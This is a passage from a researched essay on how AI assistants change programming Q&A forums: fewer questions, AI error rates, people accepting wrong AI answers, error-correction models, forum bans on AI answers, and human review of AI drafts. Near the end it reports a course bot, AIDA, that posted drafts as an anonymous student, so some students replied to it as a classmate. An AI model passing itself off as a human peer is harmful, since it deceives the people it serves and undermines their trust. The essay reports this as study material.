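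Easy questions almost vanished, and most of the hard ones disappeared too. This weakens the hope that AI would take over routine questions and free people for difficult ones. Volunteers may now spend a larger share of their time on hard questions, but they have far fewer of them to answer. Some hard questions may have moved to places such as GitHub Issues, and AI may now answer others well.

Han and colleagues also conclude that the decline in easy questions occurred almost entirely in topics with plenty of existing material for AI to learn from. Their comparison of whole languages is more convincing evidence for this than their comparison of topics, since the most popular languages lost questions fastest. On common topics, the weekly change in the share of basic questions was 0.13 percentage points lower after ChatGPT's release than before it, a statistically significant difference. On rare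 topics it was 0.11 points lower, which was not significant. But the two shifts are nearly the same size, and the rare topics had so few questions that a real shift would have been hard to detect.

The same people may still have begun asking harder questions, perhaps because AI helped them finish the easy parts of a project faster. Dominik Gutt and Martin Quinn tested this by grouping Stack Exchange users by how often they had asked questions before ChatGPT. In an article about their study, Rotterdam School of Management (2025) reports that casual users asked about 18% fewer questions and that their remaining questions were more complex. Intensive and top users cut back less, and their questions became neither more complex nor more novel.

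If AI were helping people move on to harder problems, the heaviest users should also be asking harder questions. Gutt and Quinn's result fits better with casual users taking their easy questions to ChatGPT and bringing the rest to the forum. However, the study sorted users into three groups by how often they asked questions, not how much they knew, so a top user could be a beginner who asked often.

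On Knowledge iN, which covers far more than programming, questions shifted towards the personal. Shin and Son categorized the most-viewed questions of recent years and found a shift from basic requests for information to troubleshooting in a specific situation and requests for opinions or experience. Their examples of questions that are hard to answer by looking something up include how to tell whether a blue screen after installing a driver is a hardware or software fault, and which laptop is best for a programmer who has to carry it every day.

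Views measure what people read, which may differ from what they ask. If Naver's search engine now answers simple factual questions itself, people have less reason to open those threads, and personal questions would rise up the list even if people were asking the same questions as before. The shift could therefore come partly from AI summaries in search results and partly from private chatbots.

Answers to personal questions are also harder to correct. An expert can show that a driver doesn't support a graphics card, but if a stranger says that a laptop was comfortable to carry for two years, other people can only add their own experience. If the stranger is really a chatbot, there may be nothing in the answer that anyone can check.

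## What happens to error correction as helpers leave?

AI can change how many wrong answers remain on a forum by affecting both how many appear and how many are later corrected.

### How often are AI answers wrong?

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They checked the answers sentence by sentence, so an answer with working code was still counted if it included a single false remark. They also chose equal numbers of popular, average and unpopular questions, which isn't the mix a forum normally gets. AI has improved so much since then that the figure is now only of historical interest.

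Newer tests use different and often harder questions, so their scores can't be read as a trend. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 482 Stack Overflow questions about large open-source Java projects. Accuracy was about 58%, and about 64% when the models could look up how the parts of a project's code fit together. But both models date from mid-2024.

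*RepoProbe* (2026) covers 20 systems, including some newer ones, and also uses questions about whole code projects. Even the leading systems gave completely correct answers only moderately often. They mostly had trouble finding evidence and tracing connections between files. They rarely had trouble writing fluently, so their mistakes tend to sound convincing. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), models averaged 64% on questions about how a software library behaves and 55% on questions about a particular project's behavior.

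Most of these tests need an answer key, and forums don't have a very good one. Alebachew and colleagues used the answer the asker had accepted, without checking that it was right. When the accepted answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will lose marks, and this matters more as AI improves.

*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) looked at questions that ask how to carry out a bad plan, a kind of error that askers are especially unlikely to notice. For example, someone may ask for a complicated search pattern to extract data from an XML file (a structured text format), when such patterns break easily and a ready-made XML reader would do the job properly. A literal answer may work on the asker's first file, but a good helper also explains why the plan is a mistake and suggests a better one.

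The table compares five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the human answers that askers had accepted.

| | Stack Overflow: models | Stack Overflow: people | Other Stack Exchange sites: models | Other Stack Exchange sites: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the misconception | 47–60% | 81% | 46–63% | 90% |
| Offered a solution to the real problem | 59–71% | 67% | 46–64% | 77% |
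| Gave that solution the most emphasis | 35–41% | 52% | 23–32% | 57% |

This comparison favours people, though. Yerukola and colleagues found the questions by searching for threads where somebody had mentioned an "XY problem", programmers' name for this kind of mistake, so a person had probably already caught it. The test left out threads where everybody missed the misconception. The researchers also used the human answers to work out what each asker needed, then scored those same answers against it. The human figures therefore show people at their best, and a fair comparison would probably show a smaller gap.

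Still, the models missed about half of the misconceptions that people had caught, which is worrying for a site that posts an AI answer first. If the asker accepts an answer to the question as written, nobody may ask why they chose that approach. Stronger models have come out since, but it isn't clear how much they help. On the Stack Overflow questions, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, identified as many misconceptions as GPT-5 did.

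Nobody appears to have published an error rate for Microsoft's First Answer, or for any current model on a random sample of new forum questions, so the error rate of an AI-first forum is not yet known.

### How often do people notice?

In a follow-up to the ChatGPT study, Kabir and colleagues asked 12 programmers to judge the answers, and the programmers overlooked incorrect information 39% of the time. Most people who land on a forum page only want something that works, so they may miss more errors.

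Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people answering questions with the option of consulting a chatbot. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Their accuracy was 46% without AI, 71% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. Across all the experiments, the 1,372 participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

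Perhaps a fifth of people reject a wrong AI answer when they aren't looking for errors. The number who would then write a public correction must be much smaller. Some evidence also suggests that AI discourages checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less when they had AI, and did worse.

Marcoccia and colleagues, whose participants stopped saying "I don't know" once they had AI, suggest three possible reasons why people accept these errors. People may trust the AI, they may find it easier to commit to an answer that is already there, or fluent writing may remove the doubt that would otherwise make them pause. A warning label might reduce trust but would do little about the other two causes.

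Human correction was never very thorough either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, found that only 20.5% of the obsolete answers they observed ever received an update, and that 58.4% had probably been obsolete on the day somebody posted them. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), human evaluators compared pairs of answers without seeing where they came from, and agreed with the Stack Overflow community's choice of the better one 66% of the time. Tossing a coin would have produced 50%. (The evaluators may sometimes have been the ones who were wrong.)

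### How many readers does it take to catch an error?

Suppose that *n* people read a wrong answer, and each independently has the same probability *p* of catching the error, meaning that they notice it and do enough to get it fixed. The error survives only if none of them catches it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each reader has a 10% chance of correcting an error, the error survives 20 readers about 12% of the time and 5 readers about 59% of the time. So losing three-quarters of the readers makes the error nearly five times as likely to survive.

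AI-first placement could lower both *n* and *p*. Fewer people may read a thread closely if it already seems to have an answer, which lowers *n*. Those who do read it may defer to the AI or decide that a correction isn't worth the trouble, which lowers *p*. If experts are also leaving faster than before, *p* falls further because the remaining readers know less on average.

Better AI counteracts the loss of error correction by making fewer errors. To see how much better it would have to be, suppose people's first answers are wrong 30% of the time, a made-up figure. Of 1,000 answers, 300 start out wrong and about 36 are still wrong after 20 readers. The last column shows how many answers an AI could get wrong at first and still leave only about 36 wrong.

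| Readers | Chance that each catches the error | Errors that survive | Wrong first answers per 1,000 that leave 36 uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 12% | 300 |
| 20 | 5% | 36% | 102 |
| 5 | 10% | 59% | 62 |
| 5 | 5% | 77% | 47 |

In the last row, the AI would have to make about 84% fewer errors than people to leave no more errors uncorrected than before. An AI that made half as many errors as people would leave 116 uncorrected, about three times as many as before. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, 15 would remain, and the forum would be more accurate than it ever was with all its volunteers. An error rate that low is plausible for routine questions.

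But a better AI may also lower *p*. Readers who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one, and the mistakes that remain are probably subtle.

When someone asks a chatbot privately instead of posting in a community, only the asker reads the answer. Because the asker didn't already know the answer, even a 10% chance of catching an error may be too high an estimate. Each wrong answer misleads only one person, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to thousands of people in separate chats, and none of them can warn the others.

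### When readers aren't independent

The formula makes crowds look better than they are because it treats every error as equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that half of all errors are fairly easy, so that each reader catches them 20% of the time, and that no reader ever catches the other half. The average catch rate is still 10%, but now 51% of errors survive 20 readers, compared with 12% in the simple version, and 66% survive 5 readers.

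The rounding bug in the byte-count thread was close to the second kind, because nearly everyone thought about the problem in the same way. Losing readers makes almost no difference for errors like that. In this example, losing 15 readers raises the survival rate by only 15 percentage points, compared with 47 in the simple version.

The low update rate for obsolete answers supports a similar conclusion. If about 80% of them stay unchanged, the formula implies only about two readers per answer, each with a 10% chance of correcting it. Popular pages had far more visitors than that, so evidently most visitors weren't correctors at all. A forum could therefore lose most of its traffic with little effect on correction, but losing a few dozen correctors could end nearly all of it.

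Readers also influence each other. A high score or a green "accepted" mark makes the next reader less suspicious, while an objection in the comments makes the next reader more careful. Such objections are one way a crowd can do better than the formula predicts.

AI adds a newer kind of dependence among readers' checks. If 20 readers each check an answer by asking the chatbot that wrote it, they will tend to miss whatever it missed, so for some errors they may be no better than one reader.

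### A model of a shrinking archive

The calculation above takes the number of readers as given. Sun (2026), in *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation*, tries to explain where the helpers and questions come from in the first place. Sun's is a mathematical model of a forum whose members are both askers and potential answerers. Each period goes as follows:

1. Everyone runs into a problem. Some problems are routine, and others are new, in the sense that a public solution would add to what people know. Everyone first tries to solve their problem privately. AI makes this easier for both kinds, but especially for routine ones.

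2. People who fail decide whether to post. They do so if the value of an answer, multiplied by the chance of getting one, is greater than the trouble of writing up the question.

3. Everyone also decides whether to volunteer or get on with their own work. The ablest people gain most from their own work, so they are the first to stop volunteering. AI makes own work more rewarding, so more people stop.

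4. Each remaining volunteer can take on at most one question. They answer it if the reward (reputation, satisfaction and a wish to see the archive grow) is greater than the effort. A bigger archive makes answering easier.

5. Answers to new problems join the archive, while a fixed share of the archive goes out of date.

If *K* is the size of the archive, *λ* the share that goes out of date and *h* the new knowledge, the archive's size in the next period is (1 − *λ*)*K* + *h*. The archive grows when *h* is larger than *λK* and shrinks when *h* is smaller.

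AI reduces *h* if fewer new problems reach the forum. It may also change the share of posted questions that get an answer, but the direction isn't obvious. When volunteers are scarce, this share is the number of volunteers divided by the number of questions, multiplied by the proportion of questions that volunteers are willing to answer once they see them. Fewer questions compete for each volunteer, and the remaining questions are more interesting, so volunteers are more willing to answer them. Both effects raise the share, but the drop in the number of volunteers lowers it.

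Suppose a forum has 100 questions and 60 volunteers, who answer half of the questions they see. The share answered is 60/100 × 50%, or 30%. Then AI takes away half the questions, and volunteers become willing to answer 60% of what they see:

| Volunteers who remain | Share of the 50 questions answered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36% | 18 |
| 25 | 30% | 15 |
| 20 | 24% | 12 |

The share answered falls only if fewer than 25 volunteers remain, a loss of more than 58%. But in every row the archive gets fewer than the 30 answers it got before, so someone who looked only at the share could think the forum was doing better.

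According to Sun, an earlier model by the economist Gans included only the two helpful forces and so predicted that contributors would become more willing to answer. Adding the loss of volunteers makes the prediction less definite but gives researchers something to test. If AI were only taking questions away, the remaining questions should get answered more often, so if the number of questions and the share answered both fall, volunteers must be leaving too.

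Sun calls it an open question whether the share has fallen. The early estimates for Stack Overflow and the longer waits for a first answer on several Stack Exchange sites may reflect a shortage of volunteers, but neither settles the question.

### Where the point of no return comes from

The model can also produce a minimum viable archive, a size below which the forum dies out. When the archive is nearly empty, answering takes so much effort that nobody posts, and the remaining knowledge goes out of date. With a medium-sized archive, answering is easier, and new knowledge arrives faster than old knowledge goes out of date. With a very large archive, the tools built on it become so good that people would rather use them for their own work than volunteer, and growth stops again.

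New knowledge per unit of archive is therefore low when the archive is very small or very large and high in between, and it equals the rate of decay at two sizes. The larger size is stable, because a forum slightly above or below it tends to return to it. The smaller size is the threshold below which a forum keeps shrinking instead of recovering.

This threshold exists even without AI, and in Sun's worked example it is about 0.15 units in both cases. AI lowers the archive's stable size from 2.64 units to 1.55, a fall of about 41%. The smaller archive is still about ten times the threshold, so the forum survives in this example.

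The smaller forum does have less room for bad luck. In the example, 15% of the archive goes out of date each period, so if another crisis stopped all new answers, the archive would drop below the threshold after 15 periods instead of 18. The difference is fairly modest, and less alarming than the phrase "minimum viable archive" suggests.

Sun describes the example as illustrative and hasn't fitted it to data, so it shows that such a threshold is possible under certain assumptions and says nothing about whether Stack Overflow is near one. Several of those assumptions are doubtful or untested:

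- AI makes people's own work more rewarding but doesn't make answering easier. Yet Shan and Qiu found that AI users on Stack Overflow wrote more answers per day. If AI also lowered the effort of answering, fewer volunteers would leave.

- The ablest people leave first. High-reputation users on Stack Overflow did start to leave faster, but less established users had tended to leave before them.

- A large enough archive eventually draws every last volunteer away. Stack Overflow grew for years before its decline, and nobody has shown that its own usefulness drove people off.

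- Every answer to a new problem adds the same amount of knowledge. The model contains no wrong answers, and therefore no corrections. It also leaves out any difference in skill between the volunteers who stay and those who leave.

Sun's model explains how a forum could run out of answers. But a forum could also keep producing answers while losing the people who check them, and it would still count as a success under the model.

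The model also doesn't include AI-first placement, since its AI works only in private. A public AI reply would add a solution to the archive without any volunteer, which private help doesn't do, but it would also reduce the recognition people get for answering underneath. Which effect is larger would depend on how often the AI is right and how much volunteers care about coming second.

### Will there be new correctors?

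Sun also discusses a 2026 model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which AI advice replaces effort that would have taught people something, and general knowledge can collapse as a result. They propose making AI less accurate on purpose, but it would be hard to persuade people to accept that.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea in three experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved a series of problems with or without a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping was a sign that they were unwilling to try.

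| | Solved: never had AI | Solved: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 73% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test without being able to do fractions. As a result, the control group lost 41 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of its 191. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

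How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well at the start. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task.

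This is limited evidence about the people who will correct errors in the future. The problems were fractions and short reading passages, the final test came immediately after the assistant was removed, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day. People who correct code will usually have AI to help them. Some of the drop may also just be annoyance at losing a tool partway through.

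The results bear on one requirement of error correction, the willingness to keep working on a problem when an answer is easily available. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) is a little more directly relevant to correction. Talking to an AI made people less likely to believe false claims but didn't give them any lasting skill at spotting new ones.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports that some software engineering students stopped evaluating the information and code that AI gave them, and turned to it even more when they got stuck. Some also felt ashamed of relying on it. One called AI a "gaslighter" because it sounded so confident when it was wrong that inexperienced students began to doubt what they knew. Such a student may abandon a right answer for a wrong one, which is worse than having no corrector at all. The study was qualitative, so it can't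 show how common these experiences are.

Beginners on a forum could watch other people correct mistakes, because the wrong answer, the objection and the author's reply were all on one page.

### What AI developers lose

AI models have also learned from these public exchanges. Alebachew and colleagues tested two models and found that high scores often came from reproducing Stack Overflow answers word for word, and that both models did worse on questions posted after their training data ended. That gap is what one would expect if the models had relied on answers written by volunteers, though some of it may reflect newer or harder questions.

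The archive matters most for new software, because older tools already have plenty of public answers. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) gives examples of questions posted on Stack Exchange between July 2024 and July 2025, including some about connecting programs to Claude 3.5 and about LangGraph, a tool for building AI agents. If people now take such questions to a chatbot, the next model will have no public answers to learn from.

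Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, also point out the need for up-to-date data. So far the shortage hasn't stopped AI from improving, perhaps because developers can also train models on code, documentation and the results of running programs. The harm to AI companies may therefore be smaller than early critics feared. Their competitors and the public have lost more, because only the company itself can learn from its users' chats.

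### Can AI correct its own mistakes?

If AI can find and fix its own errors, a shortage of human correctors matters much less. There are three main versions of this reply. They differ in how well they catch errors, and also in what they leave behind for other people to inspect:

| What catches the error | What the public can inspect afterwards |
|---|---|
| A volunteer on a forum | The wrong answer, the objection and usually the fix |
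| A second AI model, before the answer appears | Only the final answer |
| A user's complaint in a private chat | Nothing |
| A public test suite | The test, and the change to the code |
| An edit to public documentation | The new text, and often the old version |

A second model is the most direct substitute for a human reader. It could recheck millions of old answers whenever a piece of software changed, which volunteers never came close to doing. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% do. Models trained on similar data probably miss many of the same errors, so the true figure would be somewhere between 1% and 10%.

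*UQ* (2025) tested AI screening on unanswered Stack Exchange questions. AI models screened proposed answers, and people checked those that passed. Some of these answers were correct and others were wrong, so the screening was useful but people were still needed. Today's models would presumably do better, though it also gets harder for people to tell whether an answer to an unsolved question is correct.

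Another limit is that AI checkers may be better at recognising a correction somebody has already proposed than at coming up with one. In the XYBench tests, Yerukola and colleagues showed models two responses to a Stack Overflow question, one literal and one that dealt with the real problem. The models chose the better response 71% to 84% of the time, but were much less likely to produce it themselves. If so, an AI checker would make the few remaining volunteers more useful without replacing them.

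A site could publish the checker's objections under the AI's answer, where readers could judge them as they would a comment. If the check happens before the answer appears, the public can't tell what the checker caught or whether there was a checker at all.

Private chats do produce feedback. When users tell a chatbot that its code doesn't run, the company can use this to improve the next model, so one person's complaint may eventually help millions of others, which no forum comment ever did. But this works only for errors that users notice, and they would easily miss insecure code that runs. Someone who accepts a wrong answer and thanks the chatbot tells the company that the answer was right. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed about four-fifths of the wrong advice they looked at.

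Sun suggests publishing some of these private solutions. If a chatbot searched a forum and found no answer, it could ask the user for permission to post the solution they then worked out together. In Sun's example, publishing a little over half of the new problems that AI solves in private would remove the minimum viable archive. Publishing them wouldn't bring back volunteers to answer the questions that AI can't solve, and Sun acknowledges that unfiltered AI output could make an archive worse. Someone would still have to check a large volume of posts.

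Test suites are the strongest of the three replies for software. A test is a small program that checks whether another program gives the right result, and in an open-source project anyone can read and run it. A test that fed 999,999 bytes into Lundblad's code would have exposed the rounding bug at once and caught it in every later version, regardless of how many people read the page.

But someone has to think of trying 999,999, and the people who answered in that thread evidently hadn't. AI can now write many tests and may well think of cases that people miss. It can also write a test that repeats its own misunderstanding of the problem, and then the wrong code will pass. Many forum questions can't be tested like this, such as which of two designs will be easier to maintain in five years.

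Official documentation can also absorb some forum knowledge, and its maintainers often know more than any volunteer. Alebachew and colleagues point out that developers have tended to find documentation less useful and less up to date than forums. It usually describes how software should behave, while people go to a forum because theirs behaves differently. Documentation could improve quickly if AI kept it current, but maintainers would still have to find out what confused people, and they used to learn much of that from forum questions.

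## Do bans, human checks and later placement change the outcome?

A site can change its rules on AI answers quickly, whereas test suites and documentation take years to build. It can ban AI answers, have people approve them before anyone else sees them, or show them later or less prominently. Three teams have compared forums that banned AI answers with forums that didn't. The evidence on human checks comes from small trials with no comparison group, and nobody seems to have tested the timing or position of an AI answer on a help forum.

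### What happened after forums banned AI answers

By April 2023, 18 communities in the Stack Exchange network had banned AI-written answers. The bans applied to members who posted chatbot text as their own, since the sites had no official AI reply to remove. These bans can show the effect of having less AI text across a forum, which is only loosely related to the effect of moving an AI answer off the top of a thread.

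Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, estimated that bans left forums with fewer and worse questions, fewer and worse answers, and fewer resolved questions. They used generalized synthetic control, which in effect combines data from forums without a ban to match a forum's activity before its ban, then uses the combined forums' later activity to estimate what would have happened without the ban.

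Wang and Zheng think the human answers that partly replaced the AI ones were even worse. Suppose, with invented scores, that a forum has 90 human answers averaging 6 out of 10 and ten AI answers averaging 4. The average is 5.8, and deleting the AI answers should raise it to 6. If ten new human answers arrive and the average drops to 5.7, those ten must average only 3. The average would also drop if some of the best answerers left. Wang and Zheng also found that fewer and poorer answers discouraged people from asking, especially people with good questions.

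Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan found more mixed results in *Unraveling the Impact* (Information Systems Research), which compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit community. After Stack Overflow's ban, its answers became longer, more complex and more positive in tone, and received more upvotes. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

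The researchers also checked their findings with a second natural experiment, Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in spring 2023, and a scenario-based experiment with 440 people. In the scenario experiment, contributors facing a restriction on AI content did more to show what they knew. This is roughly the reverse of Ching's "signal compression", because a careful answer is better evidence of its author's knowledge if fewer people can paste in a polished one.

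The findings on how much people posted are much less reliable, because Stack Overflow's ban came within a week of ChatGPT's release. Burtch and colleagues found that Stack Overflow lost questions after ChatGPT arrived, while Reddit's programming communities did not. Comparing Stack Overflow with Reddit's AskProgramming would therefore show a fall in posts even if the ban had no effect. Italy's block of ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of a forum ban either, because it also stopped people from asking ChatGPT privately, which a forum cannot do.

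The same problem may affect Wang and Zheng's estimate. Stack Overflow dominates their data, according to a later study, and any mix of smaller forums was probably less exposed to ChatGPT.

### More questions, but fewer quick solutions

That later study, *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026), compared 15 Stack Exchange communities that had bans with 85 similar ones that didn't, from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023. It had a better chance of separating the effects of the bans from those of ChatGPT's release because communities adopted bans at different times. The busiest community received about 500 questions a week, so Stack Overflow, with roughly 25,000, can't have been included.

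Ma and colleagues ran a standard difference-in-differences analysis, then repeated it with a method designed for policies that start at different times. The standard method can give wrong estimates when start times differ because it partly compares communities that adopt a ban later with communities that already have one. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| | All communities | Science and technology | Other subjects |
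|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, standard method | +13% | +6%* | +22% |
| Questions, second method | +7%* | 0%* | +17% |
| Accepted answer within eight hours, standard method | −3.3 points | −0.7 points* | −6.7 points |
| Accepted answer within eight hours, second method | −2.3 points* | +3.8 points* | −11.4 points |

The main result of 13% more questions disappears under the second method. A change remains in the non-technical communities, where people asked 22% more questions but a smaller share got a quick answer that the asker accepted. A typical non-technical community received only about nine questions a week, so the increase is about two questions.

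Extra questions don't fully explain the drop in quick solutions in the non-technical communities, because the number of quick solutions fell as well as the share. Without a ban, about 20 in every 100 questions would have had an accepted answer within eight hours. With the ban, there were about 122 questions for every 100 before, and about 13% of them, or about 16, had an accepted answer that quickly.

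Ma and colleagues call this a loss of efficiency, and it may have been one for the askers. But some of the missing solutions may have been plausible AI answers that askers would have accepted too readily, particularly on subjects where they can't test an answer by running it. None of the three studies measured how many wrong answers the forums corrected, so a ban could have improved correction without showing up in their main results.

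The bans' effect on questions is also oddly large. A detector flagged only 3.6% of the 230,000 answers in the study as AI-written, and removing so few answers shouldn't by itself bring in a fifth more questions. Ma and colleagues think the announcement mattered because it led people to expect a human reply. This is plausible, since more of the questions after the bans came from experienced users, who are the most likely to read a forum's announcements.

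Two annotators' ratings of ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 questions from across the network help show where bans helped. Communities where ChatGPT did badly got 22% more questions after a ban. Communities where it did well had no clear gain, and their share of quick solutions fell by 5.1 percentage points. This makes sense if people bring forums the questions a chatbot can't answer, and if some volunteers had been using ChatGPT to answer the rest.

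A second explanation, that people came back for human company, has weaker support. Questions rose by 11% in communities whose posts used the most social language and by 14% in those that used the least. The two increases didn't differ significantly. Only the 11% increase was statistically significant, because the 14% estimate was less precise.

The study found no clear effect in technical communities, which are the most relevant to a site like Stack Overflow. The margin of error for questions runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 20%, so the study can't rule out a smaller version of the losses that the other two studies reported.

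### Why people may not come back

Members' AI answers were too rare for a ban to bring back many human ones. If every AI answer the detector flagged had displaced one human answer, a perfectly enforced ban would restore fewer than four answers in every hundred. Ma and colleagues found no change in answers per question, but their margin of error runs from about 12% fewer to 10% more. Their study was too small to detect even complete one-for-one displacement.

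A ban also doesn't remove causes outside the forum. Askers can still use a chatbot in private, so a volunteer who left because there were too few good questions has no reason to return. One who left over how the company treated its moderators may not hear about the new rule. Some active volunteers, meanwhile, lose a tool that seems to have helped them answer more questions, and they may not want to work without it.

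Artists seem to have responded more strongly. Fu (2026), in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, studied two Chinese art sites. Activity on Graffiti Kingdom rose, at least in the short term, after the site banned AI artwork. Creators on Lofter became less active after the site launched its own AI image generator.

Lofter is in one way closer to AI-first placement than any of the Stack Exchange bans, because the company itself introduced the AI. One picture doesn't remove the need for another in the way a correct answer can. The artists' reaction therefore suggests that people may also withdraw because they see a site's choice as a judgment of their work. But artists often depend on a site for an audience or an income, and they may care more about that judgment than someone who answers a few spreadsheet questions.

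### Did anyone enforce the bans?

Moderators used detection software and their own judgement to find AI answers, and could suspend people who posted them. Ma and colleagues found that the share of answers flagged as AI-written fell sharply in communities with a ban and rose slightly in the others. The bans partly worked, but AI answers kept appearing, and the detector could have missed some, especially if people began to disguise them.

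On Stack Overflow, enforcement later broke down for a while. Members had strongly supported the original ban, and its announcement had 5,249 more upvotes than downvotes, the highest score ever on the site's discussion board, according to Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*. When the company overruled its moderators in 2023, 125 of them signed a letter saying they would stop closing posts and handling reports. During the strike, fewer questions were closed and reports from users piled up. Stack Overflow eventually agreed to let moderators remove AI-generated posts, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024).

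Ma and colleagues' data end before that dispute, so their results probably reflect bans when enforcement was strongest. AI text was also easier to recognise then.

Enforcing a ban on AI answers takes up time that moderators could spend checking whether answers are right. The arguments it causes can also put other members off. One person whom Pang and colleagues interviewed said, "When fights break out over who used AI, I just click away." Another had moved to smaller specialist groups because they "still feel human".

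### Answer Assistant: approval before publication

Instead of banning AI answers, a site can hide each one until people have checked it. Stack Exchange tried this with Answer Assistant, a trial that moderators first saw in December 2024 and that a few communities tested in early 2025. Stack Overflow's *Answer Assistant* page describes the procedure:

1. If a question meets criteria that the community can adjust, an AI drafts a private answer.
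2. Moderators and users with enough reputation see the draft, with a label warning that it may be wrong.
3. They can edit it and vote on it.
4. If enough of them verify it and its score is positive, it becomes public under the name "Answer Bot".

The company hoped this would leave fewer questions unanswered and turn some passive readers into editors. That was reasonable, because checking a draft is a smaller first step than writing an answer.

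Reviewers needed only 50 reputation points, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. Editing posts without approval on Stack Overflow takes 2,000. A low threshold brings in more reviewers but also lets people approve answers on subjects they know little about. Critics warned that some members would approve answers without reading them, already a problem in Stack Exchange's other review queues.

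The company had intended to show an early version of Answer Bot only to the moderators of Web Applications, a community about online software, but an ordinary member noticed the bot's account and asked what it was. The company then switched the trial off there and moved it to Arts and Crafts, Raspberry Pi and User Experience.

A Web Applications moderator who was optimistic at first later advised against continuing. The drafts were long, repetitive and mostly poor, and checking and editing them took a lot of effort even on familiar subjects. The moderator doubted that many members would be willing to do this work and expected the bot to make experts less interested in answering. Another critic argued that only people who could write an answer themselves are qualified to verify one.

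That last objection is slightly overstated, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. But it is correct that checking takes a lot of volunteer time. If a forum gets 100 questions a day and each AI draft needs three reviewers for five minutes each, reviewing takes 25 hours of volunteer work a day, on top of any time people spend writing their own answers.

Answer Bot also owned the published answers, so that nobody could earn undeserved reputation from AI text. But a volunteer who turned a bad draft into a good answer didn't get the usual credit. On Community Notes, checking an AI's work takes a few clicks, which may be why so many more people do it.

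The trial was also a hard test of the AI because the bot looked mainly at old questions that nobody had answered. This kept it from competing with volunteers, but people may have skipped those questions because they were unclear or impossible to answer. The moderators' complaints don't show how good the drafts would have been on ordinary new questions, and current models would surely write better drafts.

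Stack Overflow doesn't appear to have published any results from the trial. In February 2025 a company representative said the trial would very likely end without becoming a permanent feature unless it was massively overhauled. Stack Overflow later put its *Answer Assistant* page in the past tense, but the page doesn't show how many drafts people approved or whether anyone became an editor.

The company had more success with AI that helps people ask. Its Question Assistant helps askers with a draft question and leaves the answer to others. Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, April 2025* (2025) reports that a test on all new askers kept the 12% improvement in "question success" found in smaller trials. Clearer questions save volunteers work while still letting them earn recognition for answering.

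### An instructor who checked every reply

Human checking went more smoothly on a course forum at the University of Auckland, where Qiao and colleagues tested their drafting bot, AIDA, in a programming course with 307 students. The instructor chose which questions to give the bot, could tell it what to cover or which course materials to use, and then edited or discarded the draft. Students saw an answer from the bot only after the instructor released it.

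Over six weeks, the instructor used AIDA on 95 of the 253 posts that remained on the forum. More than half of the published drafts needed fewer than ten edits, and the instructor mostly deleted text, because the drafts tended to include too much. The instructor found that the bot saved time, especially on questions answered in the assignment handouts.

The Web Applications moderator had the opposite experience, probably largely because the setting was different. The instructor had to answer every question, so a draft replaced work that was already required. For volunteers, who don't have to answer, a draft creates extra work. The instructor had also written the course materials and could usually see at once whether a draft was right.

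When the instructor didn't know the answer, they sometimes used AIDA's explanation instead of searching online. In those cases, their approval meant little more than that the answer looked plausible.

AIDA could also post as an anonymous student, and the instructor chose this for about three-quarters of the drafts they requested. Students knew that the forum had an AI module but not which posts came from it, and some replied to the bot as if it were a classmate. Qiao and colleagues hoped that apparent help from peers would encourage real help. They interviewed only the instructor and had no similar forum without the bot for comparison, so it is unclear whether the bot led students to answer each other more or less. A public forum that disguised its bot as a member would have trouble keeping its members' trust once they found out.

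### Delaying the AI answer

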